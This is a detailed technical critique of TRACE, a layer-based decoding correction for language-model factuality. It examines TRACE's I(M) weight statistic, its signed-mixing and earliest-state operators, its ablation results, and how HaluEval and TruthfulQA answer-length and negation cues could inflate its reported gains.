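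The condition about a clearer lead doesn't stop TRACE from using a misleading early layer, because it covers only the second half of the network. A large lead at layer 25 can satisfy the condition even when TRACE takes its ranking from layer 3. In the DeepSeek model, the chosen layer ranked another false answer about the Year of the Snake first, and TRACE returned that instead.

### How I(M) chooses between the other two operators

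I(M) depends only on the model's weights, so each model uses the same operator for all its one-directional questions. Three of its four ingredients measure how unequal the rows of a weight matrix are in length:

$$\text{rcv}(A) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the row lengths of } A}{\text{mean row length of } A}$$

If a matrix has three rows with lengths 1, 1 and 4, the mean length is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.71. If all the rows are equally long, this ratio is 0.

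The matrices come from attention. The key matrix helps determine which positions attention draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Ranade uses these four statistics:

- $\phi_N$, the average absolute weight of the final normalization
- $\phi_O$, the rcv of the output matrix halfway through the network
- $\phi_K$, the rcv of the key matrix a fifth of the way through
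- $\phi_V$, the rcv of the value matrix a fifth of the way through, divided by that of the value matrix halfway through

They combine into a single ratio:

$$I(M) = \frac{\phi_N\,\phi_O}{\phi_K\,\phi_V}$$

Models above 1 use signed mixing, and the others use earliest-state recovery.

| Signed mixing | I(M) | Earliest-state recovery | I(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.91 | Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 0.57 |
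| Gemma-3-1B | 6.54 | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.66 | Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.18 | LLaMA-7B | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.51 | LLaMA-13B | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.48 | LLaMA-30B | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.57 | | |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 1.30 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.18 | | |

Ranade interprets the numerator as the strength of late amplification and the denominator as the dominance of early routing, so the two balance when the ratio is 1. He doesn't derive this interpretation from how the matrices work, and the ratio's components fit it poorly. The final normalization is the only component from beyond the middle of the network, although the question is whether the late layers can be trusted. The logit lens also applies that normalization to every layer, so a large $\phi_N$ isn't specific to the late ones.

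We can't learn much about the threshold from the models tested either. None of them falls between 0.57 and 1.18, so any threshold in that range would produce the same split.

### The same model can have different values of I(M)

Ranade describes I(M) as comparable across architectures because rescaling a matrix doesn't change its rcv. Rescaling leaves the three statistics based on rcv unchanged, but it changes $\phi_N$, which is an ordinary average.

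Multiplying the DeepSeek model's final normalization weights by 0.8 and its output matrix $W_U$ by 1.25 would leave every logit at every layer unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But I(M) would fall from 1.18 to 0.94, and TRACE would switch from signed mixing to earliest-state recovery. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the general algebra for moving a normalization's weights into the next matrix without affecting the output. Moving all of the weights this way would set $\phi_N$ to 1 in every model.

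The attention matrices raise a similar problem. A head's output to the residual stream depends on its value and output matrices only through their product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has an option that turns each head's output matrix into a pure rotation and moves all the scaling into the value matrix. With the matrix laid out as Ranade defines it, every row then has the same length. This makes $\phi_O$, and therefore I(M), zero, although the head's output is unchanged.

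Gemma-style normalization multiplies by the stored weight plus 1, according to FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for running language models. Ranade doesn't mention adding 1 when he describes how to extract the weights. If he used the stored values and they are mostly positive, the correct figures for Gemma would be even higher, so its models would still use signed mixing. But the figures he reported for Gemma wouldn't be comparable with those for other model families.

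I(M) can still be meaningful for published models, because developers release weights as training left them, and training may leave recognisable patterns in their row lengths. For example, all three original LLaMA models have very low I(M) values, and all three Gemma models have high ones. However, these values could reflect a model's family rather than the reliability of its late layers.

A measure based on weights alone can avoid these problems. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how strongly one component's output lines up with what a later component reads:

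$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier component writes, $R$ is the matrix through which the later component reads, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For attention heads, $R$ and $W$ are products of the stored matrices, so changing the stored matrices without changing their products leaves $C$ the same. Wang also moves the normalization weights into the neighbouring matrices before measuring. $C$ has a known chance level, and Wang tested it by removing a group of strongly connected heads, which reduced a model's ability to copy from its prompt by 94.7%. I(M) has neither a chance level nor a comparable test of what its ingredients do.

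### What goes into the summary t

Signed mixing compares the final scores with $t$, a second set of scores for the same candidates. TRACE computes $t$ as a weighted average of the logits at about 27%, 58%, 85% and 100% of the network's depth (layers 11, 24, 34 and 40 in a 40-layer model). The weights are about 0.16, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.33, so later layers count for more.

The exact depths are 7/26, 15/26, 22/26 and 26/26, which suggests that Ranade chose them on a 26-layer model. Gemma-3-1B has 26 layers and also had the largest gains. Ranade used the same settings for every model, but they may suit Gemma-3-1B particularly well.

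The average doesn't replace the final logits completely. TRACE first selects the tokens that rank near the top at three or more of the four depths. It then gives each of them an evidence score for how much its probability rises through the second half of the network, with credit for a steady rise, a sudden jump and an accelerating rise. The score $\tilde h$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the weight of the average:

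$$\alpha = 0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma\!\left(5(\tilde h - 0.5)\right), \qquad z_t = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{average}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With these settings, $\alpha$ ranges from 0.54 for a token with no evidence to 0.96 for a token with the most evidence. Because the average already includes the final layer, that layer's total share of the new logit falls from 64% to 36% as $\alpha$ rises. TRACE then scores each answer from the new logits in the same way as in the trajectory.

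A higher evidence score can lower a rising token's logit, although Ranade writes that these features "reward tokens whose support is strengthening across depth". If a token's logit is 3, 6, 9 and 12 at the four depths, the weighted average is 8.4. With the highest evidence score, its logit in $t$ is 8.5, and with the lowest it is 10.1. The stronger the evidence that a token is rising, the more weight TRACE gives to the layers where its logit was still low. The formula therefore doesn't directly amplify a late rise, though whether the token becomes less probable also depends on the other tokens' logits.

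### Signed mixing in three cases

TRACE combines the two sets of scores as

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,b + \lambda\,t$$

and $\lambda$ can be 1, −1 or 0. If the leading candidate's margin in $t$ is no larger than in $b$, $\lambda$ is 0 and the final scores stand. Otherwise TRACE looks at the final layer's favourite. If its score is higher in $t$ than in $b$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the output is $t$. If its score is the same or lower, $\lambda$ is −1 and the output is $2b - t$.

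Suppose the final scores of two candidates are −1.0 and −1.2, so the first leads by 0.2.

| $t$ | Leader in $t$ | Favourite's score in $t$ | Output | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, −0.3) | Second, by 0.6 | Higher | $t$ = (−0.9, −0.3) | Second |
| (−1.3, −2.0) | First, by 0.7 | Lower | $2b - t$ = (−0.7, −0.4) | Second |
| (−1.4, −0.7) | Second, by 0.7 | Lower | $2b - t$ = (−0.6, −1.7) | First |

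When $t$ is (−0.9, −0.3), TRACE adopts it and the answer changes. When $t$ is (−1.3, −2.0), the first candidate scores higher in both sets of scores, yet TRACE chooses the second. When $t$ is (−1.4, −0.7), the second candidate scores higher in $t$, but TRACE keeps the first and increases its lead from 0.2 to 1.1.

In general, signed mixing changes the choice between two candidates only when $t$ raises both scores and puts the other candidate ahead of the favourite, or when $t$ lowers the favourite's score but more than doubles its lead.

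The rule for choosing the sign is hard to justify. Ranade reasons that a higher score for the favourite means the other layers support it, so $t$ is trustworthy. But when $t$ is (−0.9, −0.3), the favourite gains only 0.1 while its rival gains 0.9, so the other layers support the rival more. The rule also depends on how high the scores in $t$ are overall, which doesn't affect the ranking. Lowering both scores by 0.2, to (−1.1, −0.5), leaves the rival's lead at 0.6. But the favourite's score is now below −1.0, so TRACE reverses $t$ instead of adopting it, and the favourite wins.

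### Every MC1 gain overrules the final layer

If a correction only widens the lead of the top candidate, MC1 stays the same. Similarly, multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive number makes its probabilities sharper or flatter but doesn't change its accuracy (*The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026). Signed mixing can therefore raise MC1 only if it changes the final layer's top candidate from wrong to right on more questions than it changes it from right to wrong.

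MC2 can improve even if the answer stays the same. When the lead grows from 0.2 to 1.1, the first candidate's share of the probability rises from 55% to 75%. This raises MC2 if that candidate is true and lowers it if it is false.

Ranade says signed mixing assumes that $t$ is "a sharper reading of the same hypothesis" that is already visible at the final layer. If "hypothesis" means the candidate the final layer favours, this doesn't describe either way TRACE changes an answer. When TRACE changes the answer by adopting $t$, $t$ is sharper but favours a different candidate. When TRACE changes the answer by reversal, $t$ is a sharper reading of the same hypothesis, but TRACE chooses a different candidate. Perhaps Ranade means only that all the layers compare the same candidates, whichever one they favour. But that is always true when there are two candidates, so it gives no reason to trust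 $t$.

### Signed mixing contains both assumptions

The reversed output can also be written as $b + (b - t)$, which is the final scores plus the amount by which they exceed the summary. Layer-contrast decoding similarly favours whatever rises between an earlier layer and the last. This explains the case where both sets of scores rank the first candidate higher but TRACE still changes the answer. From $t$ to $b$, the first candidate rises by 0.3 (from −1.3 to −1.0) and the second by 0.8 (from −2.0 to −1.2). Late-layer amplification favours the larger rise, which here is enough for the second candidate to win.

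Adopting $t$ fits the opposite assumption, that earlier layers are more reliable. The final layer favours the first candidate, so if $t$ favours the second, the difference must come from the earlier layers in the blend. TRACE is then restoring a preference that the final layer had lost, which is closer to early exit than to amplification.

Signed mixing is nominally TRACE's late-layer operator, but it amplifies late changes on some questions and undoes them on others. Going by Ranade's figures, it acts on about half to nine-tenths of one-directional questions, depending on the model. The figures combine cases where it adopts $t$ with cases where it reverses $t$, so they don't show which assumption produces the gains. Because signed mixing does both, comparing it with earliest-state recovery is not a clean test of one assumption against the other.

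### Earliest-state recovery

Models with an I(M) of 1 or less never use $t$ to choose an answer, since a late-weighted summary would share any late drift. TRACE checks only whether the best final score is below −1:

$$u = \begin{cases} s_0 & \text{if } \max_i b_i < -1 \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_0$ is the set of layer-0 scores. If the final scores are −1.0 and −1.2, TRACE keeps the final answer, because −1.0 is not below −1. If they are −1.1 and −1.3, TRACE discards those scores and returns the candidate that ranks first at layer 0.

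This test is much looser than those for the other operators. Signed mixing requires $t$ to have a clearer lead than the final layer, and the decisive-layer operator has three conditions, but earliest-state recovery has no condition on layer 0. If the layer-0 scores are −9.30 and −9.29, that difference of 0.01 decides the answer, even if the final layer had a lead of 2.

By Ranade's figures, the operator replaces the final scores on about 40% of one-directional questions for LLaMA-30B and 72% for Llama-3.3-70B, though he calls it "intentionally conservative". A correct answer can easily score below −1 if its wording is unusual. A model may have high confidence that a bridge opened in 1937 and still give a low probability to the exact phrase in the list. The test result therefore depends on how predictable the wording is as well as on the model's confidence in the fact.

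The idea that the final layer has drifted could equally justify returning to a middle layer, as Halawi and colleagues did. Ranade himself avoids layer 0 in the rest of TRACE.

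## What happened when one operator was removed or forced on every model?

Ranade ran 15 models on TruthfulQA, HaluEval's questions and HaluEval's summaries, which gave 45 combinations of model and test that he calls cells. He used the same settings in every cell. He compared TRACE only with the uncorrected model, so we can't tell from his results whether TRACE works better than DoLa or any other correction method.

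TRACE improved all 45 cells on both measures, by an average of 12.26 points on MC1 and 8.65 on MC2. The largest MC1 gain was on the summaries, where Gemma-3-1B rose from 30.2% to 77.4%. Averaged over the 15 models, the MC1 scores were:

| Test | Uncorrected | With TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.8% | 36.5% |
| HaluEval, questions | 65.5% | 78.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 36.7% | 53.7% |

Ranade gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.25 to 15.64 points for the average MC1 gain. He also calculates that if gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all 45 cells improving would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Both calculations treat the cells as independent, but the models all answered the same questions and several belong to the same family. The three Gemma models account for about 40% of the total MC1 gain.

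The perfect record also depends on the settings, which Ranade varied on the same 45 cells. When he set the limit on effective dimension to exactly 1 instead of 1.0015, MC1 fell in five cells, probably because rounding errors sent some two-candidate questions to the wrong operator. He reports no separate set of models or questions for choosing the settings, so TRACE may do less well on new models or questions.

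### Many uncorrected scores were worse than guessing

On HaluEval's summaries, 13 of the 15 uncorrected models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Guessing would have raised the average score by 13 points, while TRACE raised it by 17. Always choosing the candidate that the final layer ranked second would have averaged 63.3%, almost 10 points more than TRACE.

That rule is a useful baseline, though nobody would use it in practice. If the final layer's top choice is usually wrong, a correction can gain a lot just by replacing it often, whatever the correction assumes about layers. TRACE gained an average of 21.1 points in the 17 HaluEval cells where the uncorrected model scored below 50%, and 7.2 points in the other 13.

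Those 7.2 points are better evidence for TRACE, because randomly overruling a top-ranked candidate that is usually correct would lower the score. But the gain may not come from knowledge of the facts. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a rule that picks the shortest candidate scored 95.9% on HaluEval, above the best score of any model with TRACE (88.8%). *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 on the same benchmark for a classifier that uses only the text.

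### What each operator contributed

Each of Ranade's ablations removes one part of TRACE or forces its use on every model, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two "forced" versions below, every model uses the same operator for its one-directional questions, regardless of I(M).

| Version | MC1 gain | Cells where MC1 fell | MC2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | +12.26 | 0 | +8.65 |
| Without signed mixing | +4.54 | 0 | +2.85 |
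| Without earliest-state recovery | +9.82 | 0 | +7.32 |
| Without either | +2.10 | 0 | +1.52 |
| Signed mixing forced on every model | +9.76 | 8 | +7.62 |
| Earliest-state recovery forced on every model | +4.54 | 0 | +2.85 |

TRACE sends each question to only one operator, so the operators' contributions add up. Without signed mixing or recovery, the decisive-layer operator gains 2.10 points on MC1. Restoring recovery raises the gain to 4.54 points, so recovery contributes 2.44. Restoring signed mixing instead raises it to 9.82, so signed mixing contributes 7.72. The three contributions sum to 12.26 points.

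These figures are averages over all 45 cells, including those where an operator never runs. Signed mixing runs only on the nine models with I(M) above 1, which have 27 cells, so its average gain there is 12.9 points per cell (7.72 × 45/27). Recovery runs only on the other six models, which have 18 cells, and its average gain there is 6.1 points (2.44 × 45/18).

The effect of forced mixing on those six models follows from two rows of the table. Without recovery, TRACE keeps their final scores on one-directional questions, and the overall gain is 9.82. If these models use signed mixing instead, the overall gain is 9.76. The difference of 0.06 becomes a loss of 0.15 points when spread over only 18 cells. The same arithmetic for MC2 gives:

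| Models | Measure | Signed mixing, per cell | Earliest-state recovery, per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(M) above 1 | MC1 | +12.9 | no change |
| I(M) above 1 | MC2 | +9.7 | no change |
| I(M) of 1 or less | MC1 | −0.15 | +6.1 |
| I(M) of 1 or less | MC2 | +0.75 | +3.3 |

Recovery clearly did better than signed mixing on average across the six models with low I(M). This is the study's most direct comparison of the two operators.

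The forced-mixing result is weaker evidence that late layers mislead these models. Ranade writes that forced mixing applies a late-weighted correction to models "whose late layers are least trustworthy". MC1 fell in eight cells, but the average loss was tiny, and MC2 rose on average despite falling in six cells. Overall, signed mixing seems to have been useless for these models rather than harmful. Because it sometimes amplifies late changes and sometimes undoes them, we can't tell from the ablation whether amplifying or undoing them failed.

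### A larger mixing weight helped more

Ranade also varied the size of the weight in signed mixing and calls the result "monotone". He says he stopped at 1 because larger weights can't naturally be interpreted as a mixture, though the gain apparently kept growing past that point.

With two candidates, a weight of 1 already makes every possible change to the answer when TRACE adopts the summary $t$. A larger weight can therefore change the answer only when TRACE reverses $t$ and the final layer favours the same candidate as $t$.

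Suppose this candidate leads by 0.2 in the final scores and by 0.35 in $t$, but its own score is lower in $t$. With a weight of 1, its lead after reversal is 2 × 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.05, so it still wins. With a weight of 2, the lead is 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.1, and the other candidate wins.

If the gain did keep growing, it came from rejecting candidates that scored higher in both readings. Late-layer amplification would explain this, since the gap between the two candidates' scores was narrowing between $t$ and the final layer. The low starting scores would also explain it. In 12 of the 18 HaluEval cells where signed mixing runs, the uncorrected model was wrong more often than right, so a rule that rejects the model's higher-scoring candidate more often has an advantage.

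### Recovery may never have run on the other nine models

The last row of the ablation table has exactly the same gains as the version without signed mixing. Ranade concludes that forcing recovery on models with high I(M) "discards a late amplification signal that remains useful", but the row shows only that these models lost the gain from signed mixing. It doesn't show that recovery harmed them, because their one-directional scores were no worse than with no correction.

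Recovery is unlikely to have run and changed nothing. The nine models answered 9,000 HaluEval items in total, so the average MC1 gain could stay the same to two decimal places only if the number of right answers changed by at most about two. MC2 would also have to stay the same, but replacing the final scores with layer-0 scores almost always changes each candidate's probability.

The most likely explanations are that the forced version kept the final scores for these nine models or that the row repeats the earlier result by mistake. The best final score could also have reached recovery's cut-off of −1 on almost every item, but recovery replaced the final scores on at least 40% of one-directional questions on the six models with low I(M). Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model tested, seems unlikely to have been confident enough to avoid recovery nearly every time.

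Another row of Ranade's table has a similar oddity. He reports an MC2 gain of 8.65 without the decisive-layer operator, the same as the full system's. That operator adds 1.52 points when used alone, so removing it should leave a gain of about 7.13. The corresponding MC1 figure, 10.15, is what we would expect.

The ablation therefore compares the two operators on only six models. Signed mixing helped on the other nine, but we don't know whether recovery would have helped more. Ranade's reviewer package includes data on each candidate's scores across the layers, so someone could probably check this without rerunning the models. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of TRACE yet.

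### The comparison took place almost entirely on HaluEval

For each model, only 43 of TruthfulQA's questions reach signed mixing or recovery, compared with all 1,000 HaluEval items. HaluEval therefore supplies about 96% of the questions these operators handle.

The gains are even more concentrated, with almost all of them on HaluEval. Recovery's contribution of 2.44 points per cell comes to 109.8 points over all 45 cells. The MC1 gains of the six low-I(M) models on HaluEval add up to 109.0 points, so their six TruthfulQA cells contributed only about 1 point in total. Recovery therefore raised these models' scores by about 9 points on average across the two HaluEval tests.

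Earliest-state recovery raised the six models' average MC1 on the HaluEval summaries from 38.9% to 50.3%, about what guessing would achieve. On the HaluEval questions, it raised the average from 71.9% to 78.7%, and all six models were already above 50% without it. The strongest evidence for earliest-state recovery is therefore a gain of 6.8 points on one set of 500 questions.

Two more ablations show how much the choice of test matters. One sends every question to signed mixing or recovery, according to the model's I(M). This leaves HaluEval unchanged but affects most of TruthfulQA. The overall MC1 gain falls to 9.31, which puts the average TruthfulQA score about 2.2 points below the uncorrected score. MC1 falls in nine of the 15 TruthfulQA cells. On HaluEval, the same operators on the same models gain an average of 15.1 points.

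The other ablation sends every question to the decisive-layer operator. In normal use, that operator raises TruthfulQA scores by about 6.3 points, but forcing it on HaluEval's items lowers their average score by about 8 points. Across all the tests, MC1 fell by 3.08 points, with drops in 25 cells.

Ranade explains these losses by the number of directions in which the candidates' scores vary. His theorem shows that mixing two sets of scores can't always promote a third candidate. That would explain why signed mixing misses some corrections on TruthfulQA, but not why the two operators together made the answers worse than before. The tests also differ in how people or models wrote the answers, how long the answers are and how often the final layer is right, and any of these could determine which operator works.

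### How well does I(M) predict the right operator?

I(M) is useful only if it predicts which operator works better on a given model. Nobody has made a working comparison on the nine high-I(M) models. For the other six, the published results give only an average and a count of losses. The eight cells where forcing signed mixing lowered MC1 are almost certainly among these six models' 12 HaluEval cells, because the decisive-layer operator still protects their TruthfulQA scores. In the other four HaluEval cells, signed mixing did not lower MC1 despite the low I(M).

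Ranade also points out that high-I(M) models gained an average of 14.76 points on MC1 from TRACE, against 8.50 for the other models. Most of this difference comes from the three Gemma models, without which the high-I(M) average is 9.7. Even a real difference wouldn't validate the choice of operator, because the comparison is between signed mixing on one group of models and recovery on another.

Ranade counts eight families among the 15 models, and no family has models on both sides of the threshold. A rule that assigned recovery to Llama, Phi and Ministral, and signed mixing to every other family, would therefore have produced the same results. I(M) would be more useful than that rule if it worked for new families, but Ranade didn't test it on any held-out models.

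Ranade also had to choose which matrices the formula would use, at what depths, and which statistics to multiply or divide by. There are only 256 ways to sort eight families into two groups, so someone who tried enough formulas would eventually find one that gave the desired grouping, even if none of its terms affected how the operators work. A better test would first calculate I(M) for several new families, then run both operators on every model.

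Changing the weights could be another test, but some changes alter I(M) without affecting the model's behaviour. In an example from *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026), doubling one attention head's key weights and halving its query weights leaves every output unchanged. If all the rows of a key matrix have length 1, doubling half of them raises $\phi_K$ from 0 to 0.33.

Some compression tools make similar changes, so TRACE could correct two equivalent copies of a model differently. Kim found a serious case of this kind of problem when ranking attention heads by their gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in the weights. Two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but their rankings led to the removal of different heads. After the removal, one version was 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%.

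Gao's rescaling of the final normalization in Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to an experiment on an ingredient of I(M). Making the normalization's output 1.2 times as large raised MC1 on TruthfulQA from 21.8% to 24.4%. If applied to the stored weights, the same change would raise I(M) by 20%. But halving the output also raised MC1 slightly, to 22.4%, and removing the normalization raised it to 22.5%, so these results don't show that a larger final normalization steadily improves the answers. Gao also didn't test whether the rescaling changed which layer-based correction worked best, which is what I(M) is supposed to predict.

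### Do other studies divide the families in the same way?

Gao's results partly match the division in TRACE, which uses signed mixing for Qwen and Gemma and recovery for Llama. Gao found that right answers emerged late more often in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama, and that DoLa helped Qwen much more than Llama. The match is less clear for Mistral AI's models. Right answers emerged late far less often in Mistral-7B than in Gao's other models, whereas TRACE puts Mixtral-8×7B above the threshold and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning below it.

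Deng also found that training a model to reverse a preference affected Qwen and Llama differently. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B settled on its answers at 64% of the network's depth instead of 52%, while Llama-3-8B settled slightly earlier, at 41% instead of 44%. Deng describes Qwen's change as a patch in the late layers that leaves the old preference intact, and Llama's as a rewrite in the middle layers. This fits the idea that late layers contribute more to the answers in Qwen than in Llama.

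However, the newer Qwen3-8B looked more like Llama in Deng's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both Qwen models in TRACE are from the Qwen3 series and have high I(M) values. Even if Llama relies less on late correction, its late layers haven't necessarily drifted away from the truth.

Another problem is that TRACE relies on the raw logit lens, which exaggerated Llama's wrong preferences about thirtyfold in Deng's tests. Signed mixing may work better on some model families simply because the lens decodes their intermediate layers more accurately.

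The results of Da Silva and colleagues suggest the opposite. The original LLaMA-7B was one of only two models that clearly improved with DoLa on TruthfulQA, and the Qwen 2 models did worse with it. By TRACE's measure, the original LLaMA models have the least trustworthy late layers of all 15, so DoLa, which amplifies late changes, should not help them.

LLaMA-7B is the only model that both studies tested, and its results are hard to explain by a fixed property of the model. DoLa improved the model's TruthfulQA scores even when the contrast used only layer 0. That contrast penalizes tokens that already have a high probability at layer 0. Earliest-state recovery favours those tokens, and it raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 score by 2.4 points on HaluEval's questions and 10.8 points on its summaries.

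## What can the earliest state know about the question?

At layer 0, the residual stream at each position holds only the embedding of the token there. The models Ranade tested tell positions apart only inside attention, so the embedding of "in" is the same at the start of a question and at the end of an answer. The logit lens therefore makes the same prediction after "in" every time. If $e_u$ is the embedding of token $u$, the layer-0 log-probability that token $v$ comes next is

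$$B(u,v) = \log\left[\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(e_u)\right)\right]_v$$

These values form a fixed table with one entry for each pair of tokens. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its table has about a billion entries. Anyone with the weights could compute the whole table without running any layers.

The layer-0 score of a whole answer is an average of entries from this table. If $q$ is the last token of the prompt and candidate $i$ consists of the tokens $v_{i,1}$ to $v_{i,m_i}$, then

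$$s_{0,i} = \frac{1}{m_i}\left[B(q, v_{i,1}) + \sum_{t=2}^{m_i} B(v_{i,t-1}, v_{i,t})\right]$$

The question enters only through $q$. When evaluation prompts end in a fixed marker such as "Answer:", as they usually do, $q$ is the same colon every time and the question has no effect. Even when $q$ varies, it does not affect the ranking of two candidates with the same length and first token.

In the bridge example, "in 1931" and "in 1937" differ only in the last step, so the gap between their layer-0 scores is a third of $B(\text{19},\text{31}) - B(\text{19},\text{37})$. If a benchmark used every pair of candidates twice, with each candidate correct once, layer 0 would score exactly 50%.

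The news article does not affect the layer-0 scores of HaluEval's summaries. If a false summary differs from the true one by a single name, the layer-0 comparison depends only on the steps within that name and the steps into and out of it.

Ranade leaves layer 0 out of the rest of TRACE for this reason, and he attributes the problem to models using one matrix for both embedding and output. The original LLaMA models have two separate matrices, but the objection holds for them too, because layer 0 contains only the input token. He doesn't explain why the objection stops applying when TRACE uses the layer-0 scores as its answer.

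In one of Ranade's examples, the question asks for a birthplace, the true answer is "Vestfold" (a region of Norway), and the false one is "born in Oslo". "Vestfold" has the most support in the earliest layers, and Ranade describes the later layers as steadily erasing that support. But layer 0 would have ranked the two answers in the same order even if the person had been born in Oslo, as long as the prompt ended in the same token.

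### How soon the context arrives

The first layers add little of what is missing. Gupta and colleagues found that the first layer mostly predicts very common words and that later layers replace most of these predictions. When the first layer's top prediction is a token outside the 1,000 most common, later layers replace it almost every time.

Facts appear in later layers than ordinary words. Under the tuned lens, words such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 of 32 on average, and one-token facts do so around layer 15. In three-token answers that the model got right, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The earlier tokens in an answer make the later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

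Layer 0 can provide a little of this help, since the table may contain a high value for "City" after "York". But "New York City" would benefit just as much if the right answer were Chicago. Layer 0 could predict well only those tokens that follow from the previous token regardless of the question.

When a prompt lists the possible answers, models seem to work in two stages. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and that the model chose between them later. On film reviews, Pythia on average ranked "positive" highest until the last layer. Taking the answer from an earlier layer in such a task would often give a default answer.

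They also checked the two stages without a lens. They took the internal state from a film-review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. This means that early in the network, the state at the answer position doesn't yet determine what kind of answer the model will give. Ranade scores candidates one at a time instead of listing them, so the depths may differ in his tests, but it would be surprising if the model chose earlier when the prompt doesn't list the options.

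### How could ignoring the question raise accuracy?

Earliest-state recovery still raised the accuracy of the six low-I(M) models by about 9 points on HaluEval. According to Ranade's figures, it replaced the final scores on slightly more than half of the items, so accuracy on those items rose by about 17 points. Layer 0 can't have contributed any knowledge about the questions. The final layer may have been so inaccurate on these items that almost any replacement would help, or the wording of the candidates may have revealed which one was true.

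HaluEval's questions offer many clues of the second kind. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reported that the false answers average 66 characters and the true ones 14. About 90% of the true answers are shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Calling every answer shorter than 25 characters true would therefore be right about 92% of the time. Friel and Sanyal rejected HaluEval for their own benchmark because ChatGPT had written its false answers on request, and they didn't expect success at spotting these to carry over to natural errors.

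Natural errors also tend to be longer, but the signal is much weaker. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on three sets of factual questions, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The length of a single answer predicted whether it was wrong with an average AUC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, reached 0.77 and 0.73. The six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues tested reached 0.973 on HaluEval's questions. A correction that favours short answers might therefore help a little in ordinary use, but testing it on HaluEval would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

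The wording of the summaries is a weaker clue to whether they are true. False summaries are usually longer than true ones, but the best length cut-off classifies only about 67% of summaries correctly. Recovery brought the six models to about 50% on this test, so its gain doesn't require any clue from the wording and could come simply from replacing choices that were wrong more often than right.

### From length to a layer-0 score

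This explanation is incomplete because TRACE divides each score by the number of tokens, so layer 0 doesn't automatically favour short answers. For length to matter, short and long answers would have to contain different kinds of tokens.

Suppose layer 0 gives common words such as "was" and "the" a log-probability of −12 and all other tokens −10. A short name with no common words then averages −10 per token. A sentence in which half the tokens are common words averages −11, so the name scores higher. If layer 0 instead gave the common words −6, the sentence would average −8 and score higher than the name.

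The corpus-frequency guesses described above would therefore favour the long false answers. But those guesses come from the tuned lens, and TRACE uses the raw one. Under the raw lens, Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with tokens outside the thousand commonest dominating the early layers and common tokens getting far less probability than at the last layer. They blame the raw lens's inability to decode early states. If the same happens at layer 0 in Ranade's six models, recovery would tend to choose names over sentences. That is the right preference for HaluEval's questions, but it would come from a decoding error. (Gupta and colleagues didn't test any of the six, although two of their four models are from the Llama family.)

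Dividing by length may also explain why the final layer makes mistakes that recovery can correct. Suppose the true answer is a single token with a log-probability of −1.8, and the false answer is a ten-token sentence. The sentence's first token has a log-probability of −3, and the other nine have −1 each because each word makes the next one easier to predict. The false answer averages −1.2, so it ranks above the true one, although its total probability is about 6 in a million and the true answer's is 17%. Both scores are below −1, so TRACE would discard them and return the layer-0 ranking.

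In that case, the error comes from how TRACE compares answers of different lengths, not from drift in the late layers. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would correct this example without using an earlier layer. But it would also favour short answers in general, so it would need the same checks on HaluEval as recovery does.

### The clues in TruthfulQA are different

Namjoo and colleagues report that the true answers on TruthfulQA are slightly longer than the false ones and more often open with a negation (25% compared with 6%). About four in five answers that open with a negation are therefore true. Layer 0 could use the negation pattern through a single entry in the table, the one for "No" after the last token of the prompt. If that entry is high, recovery will lean towards "No" on every question, which would usually be right on a benchmark about popular misconceptions.

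Without the number of negations, the accuracy of the six-feature classifier drops from 68.9% to 62.5%. No other single feature matters nearly as much.

Some methods do much better than layer 0 without seeing the question, but layer 0 can't work the same way. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, describes a decision tree that could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version. Tricks such as picking the odd one out require seeing all the options at once, as *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains, whereas layer 0 scores each candidate separately. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned language model that reached 83% on the two-option version from the answers alone. That model can use knowledge of the world, since a sentence like "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false whatever the question was. Layer 0 has only as much of this knowledge as a pair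 of neighbouring tokens can hold.

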